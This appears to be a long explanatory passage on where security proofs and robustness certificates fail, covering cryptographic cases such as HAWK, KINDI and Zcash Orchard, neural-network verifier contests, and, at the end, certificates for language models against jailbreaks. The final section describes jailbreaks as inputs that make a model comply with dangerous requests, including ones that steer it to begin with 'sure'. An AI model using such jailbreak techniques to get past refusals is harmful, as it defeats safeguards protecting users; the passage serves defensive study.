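TLS 1.1, published in 2006, tried to stop the padding attack by making the rejection times almost equal, and people considered the remaining difference too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved its encryption secure provided that the receiver never reveals why it rejected a message, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 Paterson, now working with AlFardan, exploited that difference in timing. The current version, TLS 1.3, no longer uses this kind of encryption.

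Koblitz and Menezes present this history as a cycle in which each proof leaves out a detail that attackers then exploit. But the 2011 paper stated the condition that failed, so a careful reader would have known to check it. Krawczyk's assurance to users in 2001 is harder to defend, because the theorem did not cover the protocol they were running.

A narrow definition can also leave systems open to attack decades later. The standard definition of a secure signature, from the 1980s, does not rule out a thief claiming Bob's lottery winnings by creating a new public key that matches Bob's signature. In 2015 this attack turned out to work on a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any website. The developers fixed the protocol before anyone used it.

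### Mistakes in the proof

OAEP prepares a message for encryption with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it with a proof in 1994, and seven years passed before Shoup found a gap in the argument. The damage was limited, because other cryptographers soon gave a valid proof, with a looser bound, for OAEP combined with RSA. (Neither proof covers an attack that James Manger published in 2001, which uses error messages or timing to learn why the receiver rejected a message.)

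OCB2 is a method that encrypts data and protects it against tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as a standard in 2009. Researchers published practical attacks on it in 2018. Rogaway helped found the practical branch of provable security, so inexperience does not explain the error in the proof.

Koblitz and Menezes list ten of the most notable flawed proofs, seven of which appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences, Crypto and Eurocrypt. Six of the ten errors went undetected for seven years or more. Researchers repaired one of the proofs, a 2005 proof for CBC MAC (later than the proof behind the bound in the first section), but the new bound was looser. Another proof was for XLS, a method for encrypting messages that don't divide evenly into blocks, which turned out to be completely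 insecure. Koblitz and Menezes advise people to assume the worst about an error until somebody shows that it is harmless.

They blame the delays on the field's working habits. Authors and reviewers work to conference deadlines, and proofs usually go into an appendix that reviewers are not expected to read. Bellare and Rogaway themselves wrote that many proofs in cryptography "have become essentially unverifiable".

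An AI model found the most recent of these errors, which was in KINDI, a candidate in NIST's competition for encryption that resists quantum computers. KINDI lets two parties agree on a key. An attacker may send altered ciphertexts (encrypted messages) to such a system and watch how it reacts. The usual defence is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, in which the receiver re-encrypts the decrypted result and rejects the message if the two ciphertexts differ. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, and justified doing so with a lemma that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given key.

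*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 exploited an error in the lemma. A slightly altered ciphertext can decrypt to the same key, and the model used this to recover the secret key. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of the error. NIST did not select KINDI, and they note that candidates dropped early have often received little study.

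### What HAWK's proof had assumed

HAWK is a signature scheme that was meant to resist quantum computers. It starts from a very simple lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The secret key is a transformation that disguises this lattice, and the public key describes the disguised lattice. To recover a usable secret key, an attacker has to find a transformation that leads back to the simple lattice.

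NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) announced on May 14 that HAWK was still a candidate. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret key. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack appeared on NIST's mailing list, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

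| Parameter set | Earlier estimate of the cost | Cost after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small target for researchers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512, proposed for use | 2^150 | at most 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024, proposed for use | 2^288 | at most 2^182 |

The last two rows come from Straznickas and Weis's technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, and count elementary computing steps. The HAWK-256 row uses a simpler measure, and Straznickas and Weis's own figure for the work previously needed is 2^62. They recovered HAWK-256 keys within a few hours on a single server. Breaking the larger parameter sets is still impractical, although the paper's less cautious estimate for HAWK-512 is only about 2^81. The attack still takes exponential time, and it does not work against Falcon, another lattice signature scheme.

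The proof was less closely tied to a failed hardness assumption here than it first appears. The specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), contains a reduction in a version of the random oracle model that turns any successful forger into a solver of the "one-more shortest vector problem". This problem is a game in which the attacker receives many short vectors (arrows between lattice points) and has to produce one more. The definition has to exclude new short vectors that follow trivially from old ones, for instance by reversing the arrow.

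The original definition did not exclude enough transformations. In 2024, Luo and colleagues found another one that anyone can compute from the public key and use to win the original game easily. HAWK's designers added it to the exclusions and adjusted the proof, with almost no change to the bound. Koblitz and Menezes had described this pattern years earlier. If somebody solves an unusual problem and damages only the proof, the designers can switch to a slightly different problem, so researchers have little incentive to study such problems.

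The amended assumption was also false at the sizes HAWK used. Bos and colleagues acknowledge that, with HAWK's parameters, the one-more problem "can be efficiently solved". Larger keys would have avoided this, but the designers preferred small ones. They treated the proof as evidence for the general design and the failure of known attacks as evidence for the key sizes. As with the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, the theorem gave no guarantee for the keys people would have used.

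The 2026 attack therefore refuted an estimate based on earlier attacks, and the theorem is still true. Cryptographers had already come close to finding the attack. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that knowing one more symmetry of the disguised lattice would about halve HAWK's security level in bits. They took this as evidence that such symmetries are hard to find, but added that recovering the key might equally be easier than people assumed. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a way to compute such a symmetry.

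In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close to succeeding. The team had deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency and, he says, went "one step too far". HAWK can still be secure with larger keys, but it is then too inefficient to compete.

HAWK's specification also cited a published analysis as showing that HAWK has several security features beyond resistance to forgery. In the same year, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted this claim for HAWK exactly as specified. Some of these features must hold even when the attacker chooses the public key, and HAWK's reference software for verifying signatures barely checks whether a public key is valid.

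In other cases, the assumption behind the proof failed. The security proof for one encryption scheme assumed that a new problem about quadratic equations was hard, and its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security for two sets of parameters. Albrecht and colleagues recovered the private keys in 5 minutes for one set and 30 minutes for the other. Claus Schnorr observed in 2001 that a scheme for blind signatures, in which the signer does not see the message, is secure against simultaneous signing sessions only if a problem called ROS is hard. In 2021, a fast algorithm for the relevant cases of ROS broke the scheme for simultaneous sessions.

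### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. Because nobody can inspect the hidden amounts, each transaction carries a proof that it follows the rules. Developers write the rules as a list of equations called a circuit. The proof system guarantees, under its own assumptions, that the sender knows numbers that satisfy every equation, but not that the equations express the rules.

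Suppose an election uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each hidden vote x is either 0 or 1. The equation x × (x − 1) = 0 enforces this, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. If a programmer forgets this equation, a voter can set x to 7 and still produce a valid proof, because x satisfies all the remaining equations. The election result would then be wrong even though the proof system worked correctly.

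Zcash's Orchard pool had a fault of this kind. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that part of the circuit lacked a constraint, so a user could feed false inputs into an elliptic curve multiplication and still pass the check. From May 2022 until an emergency fix in early June 2026, anyone who knew about the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit coins. The security engineer Taylor Hornby found it on May 29, 2026, while reviewing the circuit with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before.

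Hornby built a working exploit for the flaw in a test environment, and the counterfeits were undetectable. Orchard hides amounts, so nobody can determine by cryptography alone whether someone exploited the flaw earlier. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because many leading cryptographers had failed to notice the flaw.

Shielded Labs, a Zcash development group, now plans to formally verify the circuit, which Wilcox and colleagues describe as a mathematical proof that no undiscovered bugs remain. Verification could reveal a missing equation, but only by comparing the circuit with a written specification, and people still have to make sure the specification is right.

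### How AI has changed the cost of finding faults

Anthropic reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The person directing the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

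These figures cover only the last step of a longer effort, so the $100,000 is not the cost of breaking an arbitrary scheme from scratch. Daniël van Gent, who had shown what another symmetry would do, thinks only one modest step was missing. Ducas thinks finding the right direction is harder than completing the final step, and notes that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

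*CryptanalysisBench* contains 191 schemes, mostly from four NIST competitions. To succeed, an AI model has to write a program that wins a standard security game against fresh secret keys, so a computer can check the result. Fluri and colleagues tested five models, each of which broke between 32 and 42 of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, though the models may have remembered some of the published attacks.

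The other 142 schemes had no published practical attack, with four exceptions. At full strength, at least one model broke 14 of them:

- **Flawed designs (2).** One was KINDI. The other was SpoC, a method for protecting data on small devices. SpoC skips an important step when a message is empty, and two models independently used this to recover the whole key with two requests.
- **Incomplete specifications (2).** LIMA's specification, for example, does not require the receiver to reject unusual encodings of a ciphertext. All five models exploited this.
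- **Programming errors (10).** These were mistakes in the designers' own software, which a correct implementation would avoid.

None of the five models broke any of the remaining 128 schemes at full strength. The models often identified the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working attack, so longer runs might succeed more often.

Easier searches also help people without specialist training check proofs. *AI grinding* describes how Olejnik, who has a doctorate in computer science but none in cryptography or mathematics, examined a new paper on encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. A failure surfaced on the first day. Some permitted choices of random noise make the noise disappear, and in the usual case anyone can then compute the secret key from the public key. The paper's claimed reduction also fails. Olejnik warns that most attack ideas from AI models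 are wrong and that discarding them is the hard part.

Checking an attack can now take longer than finding it. Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, that has 7 rounds instead of 10. The attack is far too slow to run, so Anthropic's researchers had to check the argument by hand. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key.

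A scheme's survival before 2026 is weaker evidence that it is secure than it used to be, at least if few people had studied it. Attackers can now afford searches that nobody would have paid experts to do on an obscure scheme. Designers can afford them too, and unlike attackers, they can change the scheme before deploying it.

### The case for security proofs

Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, answered an early article by Koblitz and Menezes with *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), which calls their claims "utterly wrong" and argues that rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than in any other discipline. Engineers in other fields can often rely on experience of how things normally behave. But an attacker looks for abnormal situations and acts after the designer has finished, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is a poor guide. Designers can reasonably assume limits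 on the attacker's computing power, but not a particular strategy.

Every security proof needs some assumption, but Goldreich argues that this is still better than simply assuming the scheme is secure, because people can judge simple assumptions better than complicated ones. For example, a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs seem impossible for hard problems, and the reason to believe they exist is a theorem that derives them from a much simpler assumption, that some processes are easy to carry out but hard to reverse. By this standard, HAWK's one-more problem was a weak foundation, because its definition depended on a list of exceptions that turned out to be incomplete.

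Rogaway and Bellare developed practice-oriented provable security partly in reaction to Kerberos, a widely used login system. *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) describes an explanation of Kerberos written as a play, in which one character keeps proposing designs and the other keeps breaking them until the critic runs out of complaints. Rogaway objected that the only support for the final design was one critic's failure to break it. None of the Kerberos papers that he and Bellare read defined what the system was supposed to achieve. They developed a formal model for a simpler version of the problem, and researchers have since used it to analyse or improve Kerberos, SSH (which secures remote logins) and TLS.

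Proofs also prevent attacks, although these successes get less attention than breaks. The Fujisaki–Okamoto transform would normally have stopped the attack on KINDI, but KINDI's designers replaced it with their own faulty lemma. The proof for CBC MAC requires all messages to have the same length, and the method is insecure when lengths vary, so engineers can use the theorem to determine where the method is safe.

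Koblitz and Menezes accept much of this. They say that proofs enforce precision and rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. They also say that when a proof is hard to find, that can point to a weakness. But they object to what they call the misleading hype around proofs.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Goldreich's essay is mainly about how researchers should study cryptography, and it leaves practical design to people who understand the theory and exercise judgment. Koblitz and Menezes are most persuasive about what happens when a security proof reaches people who do not know its conditions. Goldreich is right that a designer should want a proof, but this does not entitle a user to treat a product as secure because its design has one.

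### Machine-checked proofs

Computers can check the steps of a proof, which should prevent errors like those in the proofs for OAEP, OCB2 and KINDI, but early results were modest. In 2006 researchers announced that software had in effect reproduced the proof for Full Domain Hash. Koblitz and Menezes found that the 14,800-line program's output formalized an intuitive argument and contained no reduction.

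Later work covered much more complicated systems. Bhargavan and colleagues implemented TLS 1.2 in about 5,000 lines of code and verified the code by machine, including many details that handwritten proofs usually leave out. But their proofs do not cover timing attacks, and timing was the weakness in TLS 1.1. A largely automated proof for TLS 1.3 followed.

By 2019, several groups had used software and handwritten proofs to analyse the mode of TLS 1.3 in which the two sides already share a secret key. In March of that year, Drucker and Gueron discovered a reflection attack on this mode, in which the attacker sends a client's own messages back to it and the client misidentifies the other party. They traced the oversight to gaps in two of the earlier analyses, one automated and one by hand. They warned that automatic tools can give wrong or incomplete results if the model does not capture all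 the assumptions.

Machine checking can therefore prevent only some of the failures in the table. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot establish that a mathematical problem is hard. Lindell would not have learned from it that the Bluetooth standard uses only one coordinate. It can help a great deal with a circuit like Orchard's, but only if the specification includes the missing rule.

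### Failures without a count of successes

These cases show how a security proof can fail to protect a system, but not how often it does. Koblitz and Menezes list more than 50 flawed proofs. Rogaway estimates that about half of academic work in cryptography follows the provable-security approach. If that holds for the field's main online archive, which received 1,251 papers in 2018, around 600 of that year's papers followed this approach, so the known errors affect a small fraction of all proofs. The true share of flawed proofs could be much higher, because few people reread most of them.

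Even an accurate error rate would not show whether proofs make systems safer. To find out, someone would have to compare schemes with proofs to similar schemes without them, and choose the schemes before knowing which had failed. NIST's competitions would be a good place to start, since candidates enter before anyone knows whether they will be broken. *CryptanalysisBench* includes 183 candidates from four of these competitions, and it classifies 47 of them (26%) as having known practical attacks. But the benchmark leaves out most of the winners, and Fluri and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 had a security proof.

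## How have certified AI models and their verifiers failed?

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that certified defences are not widely used. The known failures therefore come from research papers and verifier competitions, not from attacks on products. In most of them, the certificate was true but could easily lead people to a false conclusion. Faulty verifiers are a different problem because they issue false certificates.

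### Certificates for wrong answers

A stable answer can still be wrong. Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certificate may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence alone does not show whether somebody has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label. If its estimated probability for that label is 0.75 and σ is 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives every input, even pure noise, a certified radius of 0.34.

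Measuring certified accuracy would expose such a classifier, which would score only 10% on CIFAR-10 because the ten classes are equally common. But researchers can compute certified accuracy only on labelled test data. When a deployed model certifies a new input, there is no label to check its prediction against.

The warehouse's 94% certified accuracy doesn't measure how often certified answers are wrong, which a company that relies on certificates in operation also needs to know. Suppose that, of the 10,000 test photographs, the classifier read 9,400 correctly with a certificate and 200 wrongly with a certificate, and that the other 400 had no certificate. A certified reading of a similar parcel would then be correct about 98% of the time. If the classifier had instead read all 600 remaining photographs wrongly with a certificate, certified accuracy would be the same, but a certified reading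 would be correct only 94% of the time.

A verifier can also certify an input that an attacker has already altered. Suppose the attacker moves a clean picture by a distance d, and the verifier certifies the altered picture with radius r. If d is at most r, the clean picture lies inside the certified neighbourhood, so the model gives both pictures the same label and the attack has failed. The verifier can therefore certify a label that the attacker caused only if d is larger than r. The altered panda, for example, could get a certificate for "gibbon", but its radius would have to be smaller than the attacker's change, because the original picture has a different label.

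Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees the label won't change if the attacker is known to stay within the radius. They argue that if the attacker might go beyond it, only the absence of a certificate tells a user anything reliable. But a missing certificate is hard to interpret, because the verifier may have run out of time.

### Attackers who exceed the certified distance

No verifier can check whether an attacker will stay within the radius, because that depends on what people do. Mangal and colleagues describe objections that the distance-bounded attacker is too weak, because real attackers have no reason to respect the limit, and also too strong, because the definition allows full control over every number in the input. A thief who wants to mislead the warehouse camera probably cannot adjust individual pixels by two steps each, but can put a sticker on a parcel.

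Distance can also be a poor measure of how different two pictures look. If a picture consists of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, this change has a Euclidean length of 388, the largest possible, although a person would hardly notice it. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. These certificates also do not cover backdoors, harmful behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training.

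In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed that an attacker can exploit this gap and still get a certificate. They altered pictures by much more than the certified radius, but in ways that people find hard to notice. The certified classifiers mislabelled the pictures and gave the wrong labels certificates with large radii. These certificates were true, since small further changes would not have altered the wrong labels, although they are often called "spoofed". The result undermines the hope of detecting tampered inputs by their small radii, because an attacker can search for a wrong label with a large radius.

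Verifiers can handle some other kinds of change. One set of tasks in the 2026 verification contest concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly. The proposers computed the range of values each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier must prove that the label is the same for every picture within those ranges. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found proofs for 93 of the 100 tasks. But the movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre, so these proofs provide little evidence of how the model would behave if someone bumped the camera.

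Another set of tasks uses a generative model to produce slanted versions of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN solved all 72. The proofs cover only the slanted digits that the generative model can produce, so their value depends on how well it imitates real handwriting.

### Changes that should alter the answer

A certificate can also cover inputs that should be classified differently. Suppose a 7 on a distant hazard label differs from a 1 only by a faint stroke, two pixels long and darker than the background by 40% of the colour scale. Erasing the stroke changes all three colour values in both pixels by 0.4, a Euclidean distance of about 0.98. If the classifier correctly reads the 7 with a certified radius of 1, the certificate guarantees that it will misread the 1 as a 7.

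In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to pictures that altered the correct label, according to human labellers, but provably left certified models' predictions unchanged. They call such models excessively invariant. Making a model less sensitive to small changes can therefore make it miss changes that alter the correct label.

Certifying every picture at a large radius can make an accurate classifier impossible. If each value in a picture lies between 0 and 1, and an attacker may change each value by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier certified at this radius for every picture must therefore give every picture the label it gives to grey. The standard radii are much smaller, but a developer still has to check that no permitted change alters the correct answer. A verifier cannot check this, because it has no access to the correct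 answer.

### Certificates that help attackers

A certificate shows that no adversarial example exists within a certain radius of an input, so an attacker can skip that region when searching. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that does this. It found especially small adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks, and its median change to the input was over 10% smaller. These changes lie outside the certified radius, so they do not refute any certificate. Researchers can also use the attack to measure how loose a certificate is, because the smallest successful change gives an upper limit on the true radius and the certificate gives a lower limit.

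The 2024 paper recommends treating certificates, and the class probabilities behind them, as highly confidential. In 2025 Cullen and colleagues repeated that only people with trusted access to the model should see them.

Withholding the certified radius for each input helps only if the model is secret too. Most work on certificates assumes that the attacker knows all the model's parameters, and such an attacker can run the verifier to compute the radius. For a model behind a web service, withholding the radius is a simple precaution. The company can still publish the certified accuracy on a test set, which is much less help in attacking a particular input. Cryptographers do not face this choice with security proofs, which are public and assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key.

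### How the contest looks for false proofs

A verifier's claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check than a counterexample, which can easily be checked by running the network on it. Faulty verifiers do the most damage when they wrongly make this claim. In VNN-COMP, the annual verification contest, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof can therefore earn full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

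Two sets of tasks address this problem. One, SAT ReLU, uses 100 logical formulas, 50 that can be made true and 50 that cannot. The proposer translates each formula into a small network whose outputs can meet a stated condition only if the formula can be made true, so the right answer is known in advance. In 2026, SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, lost points on 14 of these 100 tasks.

Some tasks in SoundnessBench have planted counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. A tool that reports a proof for one of these tasks has made an error, but a tool that reports "unknown" is not penalized, even though it has failed to find the counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's results on it are less informative than those of other tools.

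The 2025 results for SoundnessBench contradict each other. In Kaulen and colleagues' tables, α,β-CROWN has counterexamples for all 50 tasks, but NeuralSAT has proofs for 12 of them and CORA for 18. Under the main scoring rule, all three tools received full credit.

The cause was a dispute about what counts as a counterexample. The organizers found that, because of rounding errors, some counterexamples violate the specification on one computer but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with a strict rule and one that allowed a tolerance of a millionth. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT had 12 more incorrect answers and CORA had 18 more, the same as the number of proofs each had reported for SoundnessBench.

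### Which tools lost points

The table shows how many answers cost each tool points in the main track.

| Tool | 2025, strict rule | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
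| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tools lose points for missing or invalid counterexamples as well as for false proofs, and the published totals do not show how many of the penalized answers were false proofs. Agate, an early version of a new tool, received no credit for any counterexample, which its developer partly blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT lost points on 86 sentence-classification tasks and 8 SoundnessBench tasks in 2026. The one penalty for α,β-CROWN was also on SoundnessBench.

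In 2025, every penalty that the tolerance added was for a proof, and five tools together lost credit for 433 proofs. SobolBox accounted for 382 of these. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV lost credit for 19 of its 190 proofs on one set of image classifiers, where the strict rule had given it the top score. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

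Some of the 433 proofs may still be correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool can prove the original statement while another finds a counterexample that holds only when a tolerance is allowed. In 2026 the organizers therefore required counterexamples to satisfy the input limits exactly, and ran the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that violates the specification only within a small tolerance still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

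The contest can thus show that a verifier is unreliable, but not that it is sound. Vibecheck, the runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding agent, had no penalties in 2026. That is encouraging, but the contest would not have detected a false proof if no other tool had found the counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The small network from the second section shows how this can work. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y = h1 + h2 − 1, and the task is to prove that y stays positive when each value of the input (1, 0) changes by up to 0.3. A verifier could write down this proof:

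1. ReLU never makes a number smaller, so h1 is at least x1 − x2, and h2 is at least x1 + x2.
2. Adding the two shows that h1 + h2 is at least 2 × x1.
3. Since x1 is at least 0.7, y is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1, which is 0.4.

The verifier has to find which inequalities to combine. The checker only has to confirm that each one holds and add them up, which it can do with exact fractions. If the verifier used branch and bound, the proof contains an argument like this for every case, and the checker also confirms that the cases cover all permitted inputs, so a hard task can produce a very long proof. But a bug in the verifier can no longer lead to a false certificate unless the checker is also faulty.

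Some verifiers produce such proofs, but the contest does not yet require them. Kaulen and colleagues in 2025 and Ladner and colleagues in 2026 called requiring them a longer-term goal.

Another approach is to write a single computer-checked proof that the verifier's own code is correct. Murray's false certificates came from a verifier with such a proof, which did not cover rounding errors in the network.

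Both approaches also depend on a correct description of the task. The contest's first specification format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. If a tool misreads the task, it may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement, as happened with Zcash's missing equation. A format introduced in 2026 has a formal grammar, which reduces this risk. But people still have to check that the specification describes the changes they care about and that the certified network is the one in the product.

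### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Even a correct certified accuracy figure can mislead people about the next version of a model. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) describes ten classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in their seed and all reached about 99.4% accuracy. The researchers ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 pictures for each classifier, with a limit of five minutes per picture.

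| Pictures | Radius | Average certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Frost on Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

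The accuracy of the digit classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, but their certified robustness differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

The researchers also surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. The researchers conclude that such improvements are unconvincing because they are smaller than the variation between random seeds.

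That conclusion goes too far. The ten classifiers had ordinary training, but many of the surveyed papers train networks to be certifiable, and the seed may matter much less for those. The spread also depends on the radius. For digits, it is largest where the average classifier certifies about half of the pictures. With only 100 pictures, the standard deviation could be as high as 5 points even if the seed only affected which pictures got a certificate, and did so at random. This could explain much of the variation for the Mars pictures at the smaller radii, but not the 28.9 points for digits.

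A developer could train several models and keep the most robust one, but the researchers object that this model may just have been lucky on the test pictures. To check, they compared each model's results on the first 50 pictures with its results on the other 50. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.966, so the best models were in fact more robust. For the Mars pictures, it fell as low as 0.31. A developer can legitimately choose the best model as long as they then measure its certified accuracy on new pictures.

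The study's finding is important for a company that retrains its model regularly, even if the spread in a typical product is much smaller. Unchanged accuracy does not show that robustness is unchanged, so if the warehouse retrains its classifier to recognize a new style of label, it cannot carry over the 94% figure.

### False certificates and false conclusions

None of these cases disproves a general theorem, such as the one behind randomized smoothing. Cryptography has a worse record in this respect, because the published proof for OCB2 was wrong. But a certificate is also a theorem, about one model and one input, and verifier errors have produced false certificates. This can happen even when the mathematics behind the verifier is correct, if the program applies it incorrectly. Randomized smoothing can also produce a false certificate without any fault, because the method allows for a small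 share of them.

In the other failures, the certificate was correct but could be read as proving more than it did. The verifier did not prove that a picture was genuine, that its label was correct, or that the next version of the model would be equally robust. Better software can reduce false certificates, but it cannot prevent these misreadings. A reviewer has to look for them in the argument that connects the certificate to the safety claim.

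### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal and colleagues defend certificates for small changes as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A model that fails under an invisible change will also fail against an attacker who can do more. They argue that nobody can formally define which inputs mean the same thing to people, so researchers need a simpler measure. They also argue that robustness to small changes is the foundation for robustness to other kinds of change.

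A reviewer can reject a model for failing a minimum requirement, but passing is not enough to justify accepting it. To reject a model, the reviewer needs a counterexample, not just a missing certificate.

The requirement also makes sense only where small changes do not alter the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues make a similar assumption, that inputs with different correct answers are far enough apart, when they argue that accuracy, robustness and efficient certification need not conflict in theory. They consider this assumption realistic. It probably is for pandas and gibbons at the standard radii, but it fails for the faint stroke on the distant label.

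Their other main argument is that certificates end the cycle of defence and attack. Cullen and colleagues describe how this cycle began. Developers trained models on adversarial examples made in a single step, and attackers responded by using several steps. Researchers then proposed defensive distillation, and others broke that too. A better attack may later lower a robustness figure measured with known attacks, but it cannot lower a certified accuracy that a sound, deterministic verifier has established for a fixed model and test set.

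This argument is convincing for changes within the certified radius. The cycle continues outside that radius, as the altered pictures by Ghiasi and colleagues show. But some hazards stay within known limits, especially when there is no attacker.

Mangal and colleagues describe a use of certificates that suits such cases. The model checks each input as it arrives and gives no answer if it cannot certify it. The warehouse could do this with a radius of 2/255 and send every parcel without a certificate to a person. If its dust measurements are right and the certificates are sound, dust could never change a reading that the system acts on. The system could still act on a wrong reading if the classifier would misread the label even through a clean lens.

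## What can be certified about a large language model?

The certificates described so far apply to models that choose one label from a short list. A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply anyway. Researchers have published certificates for several properties of language models, but these properties are much narrower than safety.

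### Why the image methods do not carry over

Image certificates rely on a distance measure under which small changes rarely alter the right answer. For text, researchers usually count changed characters, words or tokens, which is a poor measure of change in meaning. Changing one character turns "The valve is now open" into "The valve is not open", while "Please summarize this letter" and "What are the main points?" ask for the same thing but share no words.

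Extra words can also change the right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A safety detector would then be right to stop flagging the request, so nobody should want a certificate guaranteeing that it will keep doing so.

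The output is also difficult to certify, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes stability, meaning that no token of the answer changes, from validity, meaning that the answer is not in a predefined harmful set. If a model's cleaning advice begins with "To" instead of "You", the answer is not stable, but the change harms nobody. The advice becomes harmful if it recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

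Proving validity requires a definition of the harmful set, and nobody has a formal one that matches what people mean by harm. A ban on the words "mix bleach with ammonia" would also ban the warning "never mix bleach with ammonia", and it would allow the same dangerous advice in other words. Researchers therefore certify something that a program can check. Chen and colleagues describe three options:

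- **A detector.** The certificate shows that a request flagged as harmful stays flagged after a limited number of changes.
- **The first word.** Many known jailbreaks try to make the model begin its answer with "sure", so the certificate shows that it will not. Jailbreaks that aim for a different opening are not covered.
- **A judge.** The certificate shows that a judge would probably accept the model's answer as safe. This is the most general option, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and useful bounds may be hard to obtain.

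*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that several automatic judges are known to wrongly classify a model's reply as a jailbreak when it says that the question consists of unrelated words and symbols.

### Certificates for a few changed words

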